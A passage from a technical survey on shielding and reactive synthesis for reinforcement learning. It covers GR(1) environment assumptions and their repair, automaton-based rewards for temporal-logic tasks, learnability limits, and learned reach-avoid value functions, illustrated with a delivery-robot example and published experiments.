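From each state of a GR(1) game, one of the two players has a winning strategy, so if a specification is unrealizable, the environment has a strategy that defeats every system. Engineers call this a counter-strategy and use it to find what is wrong with the specification. For the original task, the counter-strategy is to keep the door shut.

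Counter-strategies are more useful when the specification already contains an assumption. Suppose a spring pushes the robot back to Depot whenever it tries the shut door, and the robot has no other way to wait in Hall. The assumption G F open is then too weak. The counter-strategy opens the door while the robot is at Depot and shuts it when the robot reaches Hall, so an engineer can see that the door has to be open when the robot tries it.

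One correction is to assume that, infinitely often, the robot is in Hall while the door is open. The robot can make this assumption false by staying at Depot, which satisfies the whole specification without delivering anything. A better correction is to assume that if the robot is in Hall infinitely often, it finds the door open there infinitely often. GR(1) can't express this assumption because it is an implication.

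### Random and fair environments

In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) study assumptions like this last one. They call an environment edge strongly fair if the environment must take it infinitely often whenever the run visits the edge's source state infinitely often. If a door is strongly fair, a robot that tries to go through it infinitely often will get through infinitely often.

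Chatterjee and colleagues prove that an agent can surely win under this strong fairness assumption exactly when it can almost surely win a version of the game with random choices. In that version, at each state where fair edges start, a random choice either selects one of them or lets the environment take one of the other edges. A designer can therefore use the algorithms for almost-sure winning even if the environment has no known probabilities. For Büchi objectives, checking whether a given set of fair edges is enough for the agent to win takes quadratic time.

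| Assumption about the door | Robots that deliver forever |
|---|---|
| Each attempt succeeds with the same positive probability, independently of the others | any robot that keeps trying, with probability one |
| Infinitely many attempts include infinitely many successes | any robot that keeps trying, on every run that meets the assumption |
| The door is open infinitely often | a robot that keeps trying in Hall until the door opens |

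The first two assumptions suit an agent that explores at random behind a shield. The third is a weaker assumption about the environment, so the robot needs a better strategy. None of them limits how long a single delivery may take, although the first gives an average time.

### Computing the missing assumption

A designer may not know which assumption is missing. Chatterjee and colleagues ran into this problem while specifying hardware. In a simplified version of their case, a system must eventually grant every request, but may not grant anything in the step after a "cancel" signal or after another grant. If the environment always sends "cancel", the system cannot meet this requirement. Assuming "cancel" never occurs solves the problem, but a system built on that assumption could ignore the signal. Assuming "cancel" is absent infinitely often is better, though it restricts the environment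 even when nobody has made a request.

Ideally, an algorithm would find the weakest assumption that works, but there may not be a single weakest one. Suppose the robot must commit to one of two halls, each with its own door and no way back. Assuming that the first door eventually opens is enough, and so is assuming that the second one does. Assuming only that at least one of them opens is weaker, but it isn't enough, because the robot doesn't know which hall to choose. Chatterjee and colleagues give a similar example with two input signals.

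Their algorithm has two steps:

1. Find the states from which the agent and the environment could succeed by cooperating, and forbid the environment to leave this set. If "ahead" could also lead to Room, this step would rule out that outcome.
2. Treat every environment edge as strongly fair, then remove edges from this list one at a time for as long as the agent can still win.

In the robot door example, the first step forbids nothing. The second step removes "the door stays shut" from the list and keeps "the door opens". The resulting list contains no unnecessary edge, but a shorter list may exist, and finding the shortest is NP-hard.

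Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*, drop the aim of a smallest assumption and ask for three other properties:

- The assumption is sufficient: the agent can win from every state where cooperation could succeed.
- It is implementable: the environment can satisfy it whatever the agent does.
- It is permissive: every run that achieves the task satisfies it.

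Permissiveness matters if another team designs the door, because the assumption then becomes part of that team's specification. Suppose two automatic doors lead from Hall to Goal. Requiring the first door to open infinitely often is sufficient, but it rules out a building that always opens the second instead. Strong fairness for both doors is stricter still. The permissive assumption puts the two doors' edges in one live group, so the environment only has to keep opening at least one door.

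The method applies the rules of strategy templates to the environment's edges. For parity objectives, a live group can also be conditional, applying only if the run keeps visiting certain states. The computation takes time at most proportional to n⁴ for a parity game with n positions. In tests on games from SYNTCOMP, the method was faster than existing approaches and produced better assumptions.

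### Winning by breaking the assumption

The formula G F open → G F Goal is also true if the door is open only finitely often, so a robot that can keep the door shut wins without delivering. The robot can't do this on the map so far, but it could if the building's locks shared one mechanism that kept the door to Goal shut while the robot was in Room. Entering Room would then keep the door shut forever and make the assumption false. The GR(1) algorithm would therefore add Room to the winning region, and a shield built from that region would be formally correct but would allow "enter", which lets the robot into the trap again.

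A designer can test for this by checking that the assumption is implementable. It isn't with the shared mechanism, because the robot can stop the environment from opening the door. In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) instead keep such assumptions and restrict the system to non-conflicting strategies, under which the environment can still meet its liveness assumptions after every finite sequence of moves. A robot in Room violates this requirement at once.

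One example is a maze of three columns and two rows. A robot has to keep visiting two opposite corners, and a moving obstacle has to keep visiting the other two. Both must pass through a middle column that is one cell wide. The specification assumes that the obstacle keeps reaching its corners, since otherwise it could block the passage forever. A standard GR(1) tool returned a strategy in which the robot waits for the obstacle to move up, then occupies the obstacle's lower corner forever. The obstacle can no longer reach that corner, so the assumption fails and the robot wins.

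No ω-regular objective can express the new requirement, because it concerns how a run could continue and not just the run itself. Majumdar and colleagues therefore add a fourth, innermost fixpoint to the algorithm. The system may now wait on an assumption only in states that still have a path towards its goal. Room has no such path, so the algorithm leaves it out. The worst-case number of set operations grows at the same rate as before.

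The new algorithm was about ten times slower on these mazes. With 20 rows, the standard algorithm took 21 seconds and produced a strategy with 64 states, while the new one took 201 seconds and produced 5,799 states. But every strategy from the standard algorithm worked by blocking the obstacle, so its speed is no advantage. When the obstacle could jump over the robot, which made blocking impossible, the standard algorithm took 37 seconds and the new one took 163.

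A non-conflicting strategy still relies on a very flexible environment. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that has to return to its lower corner to recharge before it can go up. When it needs to recharge, the robot's strategy leaves the upper corner open but blocks the way back to the lower one, so the obstacle is stuck. Their method guarantees that some way to meet the assumption remains, but not that the actual environment can use it.

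### Noticing that an assumption is false

If the door breaks and never opens again, the robot will wait in Hall forever. No monitor can prove that anything is wrong, because a broken liveness assumption, like procrastination, cannot be detected in finite time.

An engineer can replace the assumption with a bounded one, such as "the door is open at least once in every 20 steps". A monitor can detect when this fails. The bound also limits delays, because a robot that keeps trying in Hall will get through within 20 attempts. A bound that is too low causes false alarms.

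Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) build a shield that changes its specification when an assumption fails (*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*). The initial shield allows every action that obeys the safety rules and stays in the GR(1) winning region. They state that this keeps liveness achievable from every state the agent visits but does not enforce it.

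At each step, a monitor compares the environment's behaviour with the step-by-step assumptions. For liveness assumptions it can only issue a warning after a long wait. When a step-by-step assumption fails, the software pauses the agent and repairs the specification:

1. It weakens the assumptions until they permit the behaviour just observed. For this it uses inductive logic programming, a method that learns logical rules from examples.
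2. A synthesis tool checks whether the original guarantees are still realizable. If they are, it computes a new shield.
3. If they are not, the tool produces a counter-strategy, and the learner weakens the guarantees so that this counter-strategy no longer defeats them. It repeats this until the specification is realizable.
4. The tool computes a shield for the repaired specification.

The learner tries small changes first and removes a guarantee entirely only if no smaller change works. Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired assumptions permit the observed behaviour, that the new specification is realizable, and that neither the assumptions nor the guarantees are stricter than before.

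They also conclude that the agent's current state always lies in the new winning region, which seems to require more than the theorem provides. Suppose the delivery robot's specification assumed that Room unlocks from the inside, and the robot discovers in Room that it doesn't. Deliveries are still realizable from Depot without that assumption, so the check in step 2 succeeds and the repair keeps every guarantee, even though the robot is locked in Room. The conclusion would hold if the check started from the agent's current state, but the published algorithm passes only the specification to the synthesis tool.

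### Minepump

In the first experiment, an agent controls a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. The specification has two rules:

- if the water is high, the pump must run in the next step;
- if methane is present, the pump must be off in the next step, because it could cause an explosion.

The rules conflict when high water and methane occur together, so the specification assumes that this never happens. The assumption holds during training but not in deployment. When the monitor first detects both at once, the repair removes the assumption. The rules are then unrealizable, so the repair also weakens the first rule, which now requires pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane.

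The reward penalises high water, switching the pump and using electricity, whose price varies. Georgescu and colleagues trained agents with the DQN algorithm for 200,000 steps and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. An episode counts as a success if it satisfies the methane rule and the weakened pumping rule throughout.

| Controller | Training reward | Deployment reward | Deployment success |
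|---|---|---|---|
| Original symbolic controller | −850 | −821 | 0.00 |
| Repaired symbolic controller | −828 | −1018 | 1.00 |
| DQN, no shield | −883 | −672 | 0.00 |
| DQN, fixed shield, pumping rule only | −882 | −669 | 0.00 |
| DQN, fixed shield, methane rule only | −816 | −814 | 0.00 |
| DQN, fixed shield, both rules | −807 | −747 | 0.00 |
| DQN, adaptive shield | −807 | −765 | 1.00 |

(The paper's description of the two one-rule shields conflicts with its results. The labels here follow the appendix, which reports how often each agent obeyed each rule.)

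The fixed shield with both rules had no safe action to offer when the rules conflicted, so it let the agent's choice through. In every deployment episode, its agent followed the pumping rule but broke the methane rule at least once, although it spent 99% of its time in the winning region. The adaptive shield avoided this but earned about 18 points less reward, a difference that could be due to chance given the standard errors of 10 and 7.

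The repaired symbolic controller was equally compliant but earned far less. It follows one fixed strategy and pumps only when a rule requires it, whereas an agent behind a shield can learn to pump early while electricity is cheap.

These results concern safety, since both rules forbid something at a particular step. Georgescu and colleagues also describe a liveness version, in which high water must always eventually clear. This version is unrealizable on its own, because methane could stay forever and keep the pump off. They make it realizable by assuming that the mine is free of methane for two steps in a row infinitely often. In their simulation the assumption holds with probability one, because methane comes and goes at random. They report no outcomes for the liveness version, and the appendix adds only the time spent in the winning region and compliance with each safety rule.

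### Seaquest

The second experiment uses Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. The specification requires that the submarine never run out of oxygen and that it keep rescuing divers at each of four depths. It assumes that each step underwater uses one unit of oxygen from a tank of 64. In deployment, the rate doubles once the level falls to 48.

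In the published record of the repair, the software first deletes the assumption that the rate won't change at that level. The specification then becomes unrealizable, so the software also deletes the liveness goals of rescuing divers at the two greatest depths.

The submarine moves 4 units of depth per step, and the divers are at depths 24, 44, 68 and 92, so the round trips take 12, 22, 34 and 46 steps. At the faster rate, a full tank lasts only 32 steps, so the divers at depths 68 and 92 can no longer be rescued. The repair drops only those two rescues.

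Georgescu and colleagues trained agents with PPO for up to 10 million steps, using five random seeds. Success here means only that the submarine never runs out of oxygen.

| Shield | Training reward | Deployment reward | Deployment success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 142 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Fixed, based on oxygen level alone | 377 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Fixed, based on oxygen and depth | 224 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Repaired in advance | 262 | 76 | 1.00 |
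| Adaptive | 225 | 59 | 1.00 |

The adaptive shield did about as well as one that had the faster rate built in from the start. Both agents earned much less than in training. Georgescu and colleagues suggest that the agents had memorised routes that no longer worked, and that they may need retraining.

The paper doesn't report how many divers the agents rescued at the depths still in the specification. A submarine that stayed near the surface and never rescued anyone could also have a success rate of 1.00, because the shield only ensures that rescues remain possible.

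## How do shields combine with rewards for temporal-logic tasks?

The reward determines whether the Seaquest submarine rescues anyone. Designers often write such rewards by hand, but for a task in temporal logic they can derive the reward from the formula, so that the shield and the reward share one specification.

### From a formula to a reward

The agent learns on the product of the map and an automaton, the same construction that shields use. The automaton marks some transitions as accepting, and a run succeeds if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often. For repeated deliveries, the accepting transitions are the steps that arrive at Goal. The agent doesn't need a model of the map, because it can update the automaton state after each move and receive a reward on accepting transitions.

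Deterministic Büchi automata can't express some tasks, such as parking at Depot for good (F G Depot). *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which have an initial part and a final part that contains all the accepting transitions. In the paper's translation, the only nondeterministic step is the jump from the initial part to the final part. For the parking task, the final part takes an accepting transition for every step at Depot and rejects the run as soon as the robot leaves.

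In the product, the jump becomes an extra action that the robot can delay until it is at Depot and ready to stay. With this translation, the best policy on the product succeeds with the same probability as the best policy on the original MDP.

Earlier methods used deterministic Rabin automata, which offer several ways to succeed, and gave each way its own reward function. Hahn and colleagues give an example where this fails. An agent has to avoid one cell and settle in either of two others, and a random move decides which of the two it reaches first. If the agent stays in whichever one it reaches, it succeeds with probability one. But each reward function rewards only one of the two cells, so an agent that lands in the other leaves it and risks entering the forbidden cell. If both outcomes of the random move are equally likely, the agent succeeds with probability 2/3.

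### Why counting deliveries can go wrong

The obvious reward, 1 for each accepting transition with a fixed discount factor γ, can favor a policy that fails the task. Suppose the floor near Goal is slippery, so "ahead" takes the delivery robot to Goal with probability 0.9 and into Room with probability 0.1. A new action in Hall, "detour", always reaches Goal but takes five steps. With γ = 0.9, the expected return from Hall is 2.62 for always taking "ahead" and 1.26 for always taking "detour". The best policy is therefore to take "ahead", which makes nine deliveries on average before the robot is locked in Room. This policy completes the task with probability zero, although always taking "detour" would complete it with probability one.

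In this example, "detour" becomes the better choice once γ exceeds about 0.974, but a designer who doesn't know the model can't calculate that threshold. Raising γ doesn't always help. Hahn and colleagues describe a map where one action guarantees success and another is risky. The risky action either leads to more frequent accepting transitions or makes the run fail. When its probability of success is above 1/2, it maximises the long-run average reward, and also the discounted reward for every γ close enough to 1.

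Their own construction removes the incentive to hurry. It adds a sink state t and a parameter ζ between 0 and 1, and changes each accepting transition from s to s′ under action a:

- with probability ζ · P(s′ | s, a), the agent moves to s′ as before;
- with probability (1 − ζ) · P(s′ | s, a), it moves to t and stays there.

The agent maximises the probability of reaching t, without discounting. If a run of the original product takes N accepting transitions, this probability is 1 − ζᴺ, which equals 1 when N is infinite, however far apart the transitions are. On the slippery map with ζ = 0.99, the agent reaches t with probability 0.08 if it always takes "ahead" and with probability 1 if it always takes "detour".

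Hahn and colleagues prove that the construction works by bounding the probability of reaching t. Let q be the probability that a policy completes the task, and f the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into a set of states it never leaves. The probability of reaching t then lies between q and q + (1 − ζ)f. There are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so a large enough ζ makes the error (1 − ζ)f smaller than the gap in q between the best policies and the next best. If some policy completes the task with probability one, every ζ works.

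In practice, the choice of ζ still matters. In one test model, one path has many accepting transitions but ends in failure. The other has none at first but then reaches a region where they recur forever. With ζ = 0.5, a failing run with twenty accepting transitions reaches t with probability 0.999999, which a learner can't distinguish from 1. Q-learning assigned both paths the same value for small ζ and chose correctly only when ζ was close to 1. But a large ζ makes the reward rarer, and at ζ = 0.99 the robot needs 100 deliveries on average to reach t. Across 21 models of 3 to 122 states, the learned success probabilities agreed with those from a model checker.

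Discounting the reward for reaching t would bring back the original problem. With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 0.99, the slippery robot again chooses "ahead". Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, cite a proof that no translation from reachability to discounted reward preserves optimal or even near-optimal policies in general.

Procrastination can also return when actions tie in value. On the original map, "wait" and "go" at Depot both have value 1, since the robot can still reach t with probability one after either. If the robot always breaks the tie in favour of "wait", it never delivers. Hahn and colleagues noticed such ties, and their software picks uniformly at random among the best actions. For repeated deliveries, this makes the robot a fair agent on its winning region, so it keeps delivering forever with probability one.

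### What learning alone cannot guarantee

A learning algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it finds a policy within ε of the best. The sample-efficient version also requires the number of samples to be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL task is learnable in this sense exactly when every run succeeds or fails within a fixed number of steps. "Deliver within ten steps" is learnable, but "eventually deliver", "never crash" and "deliver every ten steps forever" are not.

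Suppose Hall has two doors that stick, and each attempt opens a door with probability p. One leads to Goal and the other to Room, but the robot can only guess which is which until a door opens. Yang and colleagues show that even with unlimited restarts, the robot needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. For δ = 0.1, that is about 1,600 samples at p = 0.001 and 1.6 million at p = 0.000001. Because p is unknown, no number of samples is enough for every map. Their experiments with existing algorithms showed the same dependence on p.

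Knowing the transition graph is enough to solve this example, because the graph shows which door leads to Goal. The almost-sure winning region depends only on the graph, so a designer can compute it without samples. A fair agent behind a shield for this region completes a Büchi task with probability one, and it needs samples only to complete the task faster or to earn more reward.

If no policy succeeds with probability one, the graph alone may not be enough. Suppose each door can lead to either room, with odds of 9 to 1 for one door and 1 to 9 for the other. The graph is the same whichever door is better, so the robot has to wait for the doors to open. Algorithms with PAC guarantees therefore need some information about how quickly the relevant events occur:

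- Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, use the graph and a finite time horizon.
- Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, need no graph, but they need the time within which a run probably visits every state of some set it can't leave at least twice. Their algorithm treats actions it has rarely tried as leading to success, so it keeps exploring them.

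A designer who knows only the smallest transition probability can calculate an upper bound on the time that Perez and colleagues use, but the bound grows quickly with the number of states. If the smallest probability is 1/2 and ε is 0.1, the bound is about 940 steps for five states, 61,000 for ten and 126 million for twenty.

Palasamudram and colleagues give an algorithm that doesn't need to know the smallest transition probability in advance. At stage k, it guesses that this probability is 1/2ᵏ and also sets the permitted error and failure probability to 1/2ᵏ. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many stages fail, and from some stage on every policy the algorithm produces is optimal. But that stage depends on the unknown model, so the algorithm can't detect when it has reached it.

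### A safety shield with a reward for the task

None of these results protects the agent while it is still learning. Pranger and Könighofer trained an agent to cross a slippery grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into lava. Without a shield, the agent reached a reasonable reward but slipped into the lava throughout training. Shielded agents with risk tolerances of 0.01 and 0.001 earned high rewards early and had only a few accidents.

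The simplest approach is to let the shield enforce the safety part of the specification and leave everything else to the reward, as Alshiekh and colleagues do. In one of their experiments, a simulated car earned a reward for each step it drove clockwise around a block, and the shield kept it away from the walls. The shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

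Driving around a block has no trap like Room. Suppose the delivery robot has a shield that blocks only "ledge", and learns with Hahn and colleagues' reward at ζ = 0.99. If it explores at random, then even with no time limit it reaches t in about 1% of episodes, and the other 99% end in Room without reward. With enough restarts, the robot can learn that "enter" has value 0 and "ahead" has value 1. A robot that can't restart probably gets locked in Room before it learns anything.

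### A shield for the whole task with a reward for progress

Alternatively, the shield can keep the robot in the winning region of the full product, which also rules out "enter". At ζ = 0.99, a randomly exploring robot now reaches t with probability one, after about 700 steps on average.

However, Hahn and colleagues' reward no longer helps the robot choose among the actions the shield allows. From every state in the almost-sure winning region, some policy reaches t with probability one, so every allowed action has value 1.

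A discounted reward of 1 per accepting transition failed without the shield but works better with it. Every state in the region has a positive optimal value, because the agent can reach an accepting transition from it. If an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless could settle into a set of states without accepting transitions, its value there would be zero, which contradicts optimality. Such a policy therefore takes accepting transitions infinitely often with probability one, for any γ between 0 and 1. On the slippery map, the shield blocks "ahead", and the robot learns to take "detour" from the discounted reward.

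This argument covers only rewards for accepting transitions. If the robot also earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends sorting parcels at Depot, the best discounted policy is again to wait there forever. The argument also does not cover a policy that has not yet learned to make progress.

When the agent can't see its state, the winning region can also help construct the reward. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) identifies belief supports from which the agent can complete an LTL task with probability one, and uses them to build a sound reward. Finding all of these supports takes too much computation, so the method searches for a smaller, sufficient set.

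### Synthesising first and learning afterwards

If the agent must satisfy the whole specification while it pursues an unrelated reward, the shield has to force progress too. Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015), in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, proposed such a design two years before Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to learning agents. The system plays against an environment that may be hostile, and the reward is unknown in advance. Their method has four steps:

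1. Compute a permissive strategy in Bernet and colleagues' sense, which wins and includes every memoryless winning strategy.
2. Add the strategy's memory to the game state and delete every move that the strategy forbids.
3. Learn the reward on the remaining game with maximin-Q learning, a version of Q-learning that assumes the environment makes the worst possible move.
4. Translate the learned strategy back to the original game.

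After step 2, every infinite run of the remaining game satisfies the specification, so even random exploration satisfies it. If the specification restricts only the initial state and pairs of consecutive states, a maximally permissive strategy exists and takes little computation to find. In that case, learning converges to the highest worst-case reward that any winning strategy can guarantee. For other specifications, the learned strategy still wins, but it is the best only among the strategies that the permissive strategy includes.

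For liveness tasks, a best strategy may not exist, because the agent may always earn more by putting off the task one step longer, as with sorting parcels at Depot. Wen and colleagues and *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) both give examples.

Wen and colleagues tested the method with two robots that take turns moving on a square grid. The controlled robot must avoid collisions, and it earns a reward of 1 whenever it is diagonal to the other robot, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. On a 4-by-4 grid, the learned values matched the theoretical maximum. On a 3-by-3 grid, computing the permissive strategy took 0.1 seconds and learning took 4 seconds. On a 10-by-10 grid, computing the strategy took 300 seconds and learning took 772 seconds.

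They then required the robot to keep visiting either of two corners of the 3-by-3 grid. A memoryless permissive strategy earned a discounted reward of 5.74. They compared this strategy with shields that use a counter to limit the time between corner visits.

| Counter limit | Discounted reward | Learning time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.09 | 10 s |
| 6 | 8.87 | 16 s |
| 10 | 9.46 | 42 s |
| 20 | 9.86 | 276 s |

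A robot that earned the reward on every move would have a return of 10. For each limit c, the result equals 10 − 0.9ᶜ/(1 − 0.9ᶜ), the return of a robot that misses exactly one reward every c moves. Raising the limit from 4 to 20 therefore recovers most of the lost reward, but learning takes 28 times as long.

Alshiekh and colleagues point out that this approach doesn't work with function approximation, such as neural networks, and that the synthesis step has to cover the whole system, not just the features relevant to safety.

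For the delivery robot, the three designs differ as follows.

| Design | Always blocked in Hall | Can the robot get trapped? | Can it put off deliveries forever? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety shield, reward for deliveries | ledge | yes | yes |
| Winning-region shield, reward for deliveries | enter, ledge | no | yes, unless it keeps exploring or has learned an optimal policy |
| Permissive strategy, any reward | enter, ledge | no | no |

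### Why the agent must see the automaton state

The shield for "deliver once, then park in Room" blocks "enter" before the delivery and allows it afterwards. Suppose a post-shield replaces the blocked action with "back". Choosing "enter" in Hall then sends the robot to Depot before the delivery and completes the task after it. If the robot observes only its location, the outcome appears random, and the robot learns an average value for "enter" that is wrong in both situations.

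As with deadline shields, the usual convergence results apply if the agent also observes the shield's state. Alshiekh and colleagues add that if a post-shield chooses replacement actions at random, the probabilities must not change over time. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds the extra information into the learning problem by constructing the shield as an extension of the MDP's state.

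The agent needs no extra information if the shield's decision depends only on what the agent already observes. The winning-region shield for repeated deliveries meets this condition, since it always blocks the same actions in Hall, but Wen and colleagues' shields with a counter do not.

### Experiments with automaton rewards and learned masks

Few experiments appear to combine a winning-region shield with automaton rewards. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses reward machines, which are automata that output rewards, but leaves shielding for future work.

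*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) comes close to combining a shield with rewards, but the agent learns which actions to block. The method, ACQL, derives safety conditions from transitions into states from which the task automaton can never accept, and subgoals from the remaining transitions. One neural network estimates the reward from each action, and another estimates the lowest safety score that will follow. The agent takes the action with the highest estimated reward among those whose safety estimate is above a limit.

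The method needs no model, but its mask would not stop the delivery robot from entering Room. The automaton for repeated deliveries can still accept while the robot is in Room, because only the map rules out another visit to Goal. The safety condition is therefore just "never crash", and the robot has to learn from the reward to avoid "enter".

Manganaris and colleagues compared ACQL with a reward-machine method that ends an episode after a safety violation, and with the Logical Options Framework (LOF), which learns a separate policy for each subgoal and penalises violations. They trained each method on three simulated robots with five random seeds. Training lasted 5 million steps, or 5 million steps per subgoal for LOF. They tested every policy in 16 episodes of 1,000 steps. The table gives success rates for three of the five tasks.

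| Task | Robot | ACQL | LOF | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals in order | Point mass | 84% | 99% | 0% |
| | Quadcopter | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| | Four-legged robot | 99% | 91% | 1% |
| One goal, one forbidden region | Point mass | 100% | 0% | 4% |
| | Quadcopter | 95% | 15% | 3% |
| | Four-legged robot | 85% | 9% | 4% |
| Repeated loop, one forbidden region | Point mass | 63% | 0% | 0% |
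| | Quadcopter | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| | Four-legged robot | 78% | 0% | 0% |

For the loop task, success means completing at least one loop without a violation, so these figures don't measure whether a robot would keep looping forever. LOF did about as well as ACQL on tasks without a forbidden region but rarely succeeded on tasks with one. This is good evidence for separating safety from reward, even when the agent has to learn both.

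The subgoals mattered just as much. ACQL uses hindsight experience replay, which treats a place the agent reached as the goal. Without this replay, average success over the four non-loop tasks fell from 92% to 13%. Success on the tasks with safety conditions fell from 75% to 5% when the safety network predicted a discounted sum of violations instead of the lowest future score.

ACQL provably converges to an optimal policy in finite models, but the proof doesn't guarantee how well a policy will perform after a fixed amount of training. On a task where the forbidden region disappears after the first goal, the point mass succeeded in 60% of episodes, with a standard deviation of 55 percentage points across five seeds. Those figures are possible only if three of the policies always succeeded and two always failed.

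## Does the guarantee survive a continuous, partial or wrong model?

A designer proves a shield's guarantee for a model, and the real environment may differ from that model. Wrong probabilities do no harm to an almost-sure shield as long as the model has the right transitions. Carr and colleagues also consider models with wrong transitions, and what they can tolerate depends on the objective:

- If the agent only has to avoid forbidden states, the model may contain extra transitions, provided it also contains every real one.
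- If the agent must also reach a goal with probability one, their theorem requires the model to contain exactly the real transitions.

An extra transition can only make an avoidance shield stricter. If the delivery robot's model wrongly included a chance of falling from Room into Crash, the shield would block "enter" unnecessarily, but the robot would still never crash.

When there is a goal to reach, an extra transition can add a route to the model that doesn't exist in reality. Suppose the floor plan shows a second door in Room, which leads to Depot and opens at random. In this model, a robot in Room gets out with probability one, so the almost-sure winning region includes Room and the shield allows "enter". The real Room has no such door, so a robot that enters never delivers again. It still doesn't crash, because the shield keeps it inside a region without forbidden states, so only the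 liveness half of the guarantee fails. A monitor like the one Georgescu and colleagues use could at best issue a warning after a long wait.

A shield for sure winning would still exclude Room from its winning region despite the imaginary door, because the environment picks the outcome and can keep the door shut forever. In general, adding possible outcomes to an action can never enlarge a sure-winning region. It can enlarge an almost-sure-winning region, because almost-sure winning relies on chance eventually producing a good outcome, even if that outcome exists only in the model.

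A designer who is unsure of the transitions can keep, for each action, one list of outcomes that might occur and another of outcomes that certainly can. The algorithm for almost-sure regions accepts an action if none of its outcomes leaves Y and at least one lies in X. If it checks the first condition against the first list and the second condition against the second list, it gives a region from which the real robot can still succeed. The imaginary door appears only on the first list, so Room stays out of the region. The region may be smaller than the true one, but it is productive in Junges and colleagues' sense, which is enough for the guarantee to hold.

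### Learning a reach-avoid value

Cars and drones have continuous states, such as position and speed, so a designer can't list them all. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, instead learn a function whose sign shows whether the agent can still reach the target safely. They start from two functions:

- the target function g(s), which is positive inside the target and negative outside it;
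- the safety function c(s), which is positive in allowed states and negative in forbidden ones.

Both can be distances, for instance from the nearest wall. (Hsu and colleagues use the opposite signs. The signs here match later papers.)

If a run stops at time t, its score is the smaller of g(sₜ) and the lowest value of c up to that time. The score is positive only if the run has reached the target without entering a forbidden state. Let V(s) be the best score the agent can achieve from s. It satisfies

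V(s) = min{ c(s), max{ g(s), maxₐ V(s′) } },

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. The agent can stop now or move on, and in either case its score can't exceed the current value of c.

This equation has other solutions. Let g be 1 at Goal and −1 elsewhere, and let c be −1 at Crash and 1 elsewhere. Room leads only to itself, so the equation at Room becomes V(Room) = min{1, max{−1, V(Room)}}, which every number from −1 to 1 satisfies. A learner could settle on 0.5 and treat Room as a state from which the robot can deliver.

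Hsu and colleagues remove this ambiguity with a discount factor γ:

V(s) = (1 − γ) min{ c(s), g(s) } + γ min{ c(s), max{ g(s), maxₐ V(s′) } }.

One can read 1 − γ as the probability that the run ends at this step, in which case only the current state counts. In Room, the only solution is now −1. Applying the right-hand side to any two guesses for V shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size, because taking a maximum or minimum never enlarges a difference. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single solution. With finitely many states and actions, Q-learning based on this update also converges with probability one, under the usual conditions on exploration and learning rates.

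The exact solution is conservative, so V is positive only where the agent can succeed. In the example, a state k steps from Goal has the value 2γᵏ − 1, which is positive when γᵏ is above 1/2. The set of states with positive values extends up to 6 steps from Goal with γ = 0.9 and up to 68 with γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.6, it leaves out even Depot, two steps from Goal. Hsu and colleagues prove that raising γ never removes a state from this set, and that under mild conditions the set approaches the true reach-avoid set as γ approaches 1. In their more complex tests, starting with a very high γ made learning extremely slow, so they raised it gradually.

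A reach-avoid set guarantees safety only until the agent first reaches the target. Hsu and colleagues point out that it can include states from which the agent can reach the target but can't avoid failure afterwards. A robot that has to deliver repeatedly would need a stronger condition.

### Checking the learned values

A neural network only approximates V, so its errors can break the conservative guarantee. Hsu and colleagues compared the network's predictions with what happened when they ran the learned policy. A false success is a state where the network predicts success but the policy fails, and a false failure is the reverse.

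| System | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Car that turns sharply | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car that turns less sharply | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander | 20% | 4% |
| Attacker and defender cars | 23.3% | 6.7% |

They therefore treat the network as untrusted and add a filter. When the agent proposes an action, a simulator applies it and then follows the learned reach-avoid policy. If the simulated run reaches the target safely, the agent may take the action. Otherwise, the reach-avoid policy acts instead. For the two cars, using simulated runs as predictions reduced the false-success rate to 0, with false-failure rates of 4.8% and 2.5%. The false-success rate is 0 by design, because the prediction is the outcome of the simulated run itself. This carries over to the real world only if the simulator is accurate.

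The filter keeps the target within reach but doesn't force the agent to go there, so the delivery robot could still wait at Depot forever.

In the game with two cars, the attacker tries to reach a target before the defender catches it. Winning a simulated run is weak evidence that the attacker can win against any defence, because each run tests only one. Hsu and colleagues sampled starting states and tried 59,049 sequences of defender moves, then searched further where the first search was inconclusive. In 33% of the states where the attacker had won the simulated run, they found a defence that stopped it.

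Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, address both the discount and the opponent. Their update is

V(s) = maxₐ min_d min{ c(s), max{ g(s), γV(s′) } },

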